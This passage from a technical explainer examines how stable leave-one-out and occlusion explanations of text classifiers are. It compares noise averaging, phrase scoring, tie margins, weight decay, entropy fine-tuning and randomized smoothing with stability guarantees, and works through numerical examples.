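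The formal evidence concerns other methods. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that an explanation averaged over noisy copies of the input can change no faster than the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the amount of noise. Doubling the noise therefore halves this limit. With enough noise, the explanation hardly depends on the input, which brings back the problem of the constant explanation.

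Averaging over words that could fill the gap, instead of using a fixed replacement, may make scores less stable. An edit elsewhere in the text can change which words a language model proposes, as well as how the classifier responds to them. Lin and colleagues' bound is larger for this method because the proposed words can change. In their test on artificial data, the largest score changes were also bigger than with fixed replacements.

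Scoring whole phrases instead of single words takes fewer model calls and reduces some of the interactions between words. In the film review, removing "dull, boring" as one phrase lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, so the phrase scores 0.40. After the editor cuts "boring", the remaining "dull" scores 0.35. This is still higher than the score for "badly acted", which is 0.20 in both versions if "acted" has no effect of its own. Scoring phrases doesn't help when the redundant words are far apart, and an edit may change how the software divides the text into phrases.

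Reporting ties doesn't change the scores, but it stops the interface from presenting a word with a negligible lead as the main reason. A company can set the margin for a tie by explaining a few hundred of its own texts before and after typical corrections and recording how much the gaps between leading words change. If 95% of the changes are below 0.04, the software can show every word within 0.04 of the top score as tied. With scores of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.12, it would highlight the first two equally. Setting the margin takes 8,400 model calls for 200 texts of 20 words with one correction each, and later explanations need no extra calls. A word close to the margin can still move in or out of the tied group.

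The software could also show the margin as an interval around each score. Exact leave-one-out scores have no sampling error, so the interval describes how much scores vary between edits. If the probabilities come from repeated runs, the interval also has to include sampling error.

Ju and colleagues suggest leaving uncertain predictions out of stability tests because the model's reasoning is more random for those predictions. That may help, but leave-one-out also has trouble with very confident predictions, which produce ties.

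#### Changing how the model is trained

Weight decay is a common training penalty that keeps a network's weights small, which tends to make its output change more slowly as the input changes. Lin and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of weight decay on wine measurements and three sets of images, then added noise to the inputs. Occlusion scores changed less in networks trained with more weight decay.

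On the wine data and the handwritten digits, the result also held for rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, so smaller weights shrinking all the scores would not explain it there. Accuracy barely changed on three of the four datasets, though heavy weight decay could lower it on the fourth. The result may not carry over to text, because swapping a word is a larger and more abrupt change than adding a little noise to a measurement.

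Training on occluded texts might also help, but Hase and colleagues did not measure whether it made explanations change less after edits.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to be uncertain when a text has lost too many words. They first shortened the training texts by input reduction, then trained the model to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \beta \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\bigl(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr)$$

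The first sum rewards correct answers on the ordinary texts x. The second, weighted by β, rewards entropy, H, on the shortened texts x̃. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers.

Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. For SQuAD, the questions left after input reduction grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's scores on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The question about how Tesla spent Astor's money, which had shrunk to "did", now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". The gains were smaller on SNLI, and people's accuracy on its neutral examples fell from 52.7% to 50.5%. Fine-tuning on texts shortened at random did not produce these gains.

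These measurements don't show whether explanations became more stable, because Feng and colleagues did not compare leave-one-out scores before and after an edit. A model that becomes less certain when an important word is missing should give that word a higher score, which could widen the gap between it and the other words. But the model's outputs may also change more whenever an editor deletes something, so explanations could become either more or less stable.

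#### Random masking with a guarantee

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) changed the classifier so that no single word can affect it much. Their smoothed classifier averages the original classifier's outputs over copies of the text in which each word stays visible with probability λ. They choose which words to hide in each copy so that 64 copies give an exact average.

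Their guarantee concerns a set of words that an explanation has selected. Software hides the rest of the text, then reveals some of it again. Revealing one word changes a smoothed probability by at most λ, because the word is missing from the other copies anyway. The top label can lose λ and the runner-up can gain λ, so if the top label leads by G, its lead must survive as long as the number of revealed words is less than

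$$\frac{G}{2\lambda}$$

With G = 0.9 and λ = 1/4, the limit is 1.8, so revealing any one word cannot change the label. With λ = 1/8, the limit rises to 3.6, so revealing any three words cannot change it, but the classifier then has to use copies missing seven-eighths of their words. Accuracy falls as λ gets smaller, though masking reduced RoBERTa's accuracy less than that of one of the image models.

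This guarantee doesn't cover the top-ranked word in a leave-one-out explanation. Hiding another word can move each occluded output by up to λ, so the top-ranked word's lead would have to exceed 2λ to guarantee that it stays first. But every leave-one-out score of the smoothed classifier lies between −λ and λ, so no lead can exceed 2λ.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the all-or-nothing guarantee with a rate, the share of ways to reveal up to r more words that leave the label unchanged. They estimate it by random sampling, which works on an ordinary classifier without smoothing. To get within ε of the true rate, with a chance η of failing, the number of samples must be at least

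$$\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Keeping the error within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 calls, whatever the length of the text. If 59 samples all leave the label unchanged, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the possible additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this certifying the stricter guarantee, but it still allows rare exceptions.

The study tested four explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP but not leave-one-out. It measured how often the model's label stays the same when more of the same text becomes visible. This differs from explanation stability, which is whether the scores stay the same after an edit. The methods' rates were harder to tell apart with RoBERTa on tweets than with image classifiers.

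Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, which hides no more than half the words on average, generally made the label more stable without the large loss of accuracy that heavy smoothing causes. Smoothing could also make leave-one-out scores more stable, as the toy classifier that needs either "dull" or "boring" suggests. Without smoothing, deleting "boring" raises the score for "dull" from 0 to 1. If each word stays visible independently half the time, the smoothed output is 0.75 with both words and 0.5 with one, so the score for "dull" rises only from 0.25 to 0.5. These scores describe the smoothed classifier, so they explain a company's decisions only if the company uses that classifier to make them.
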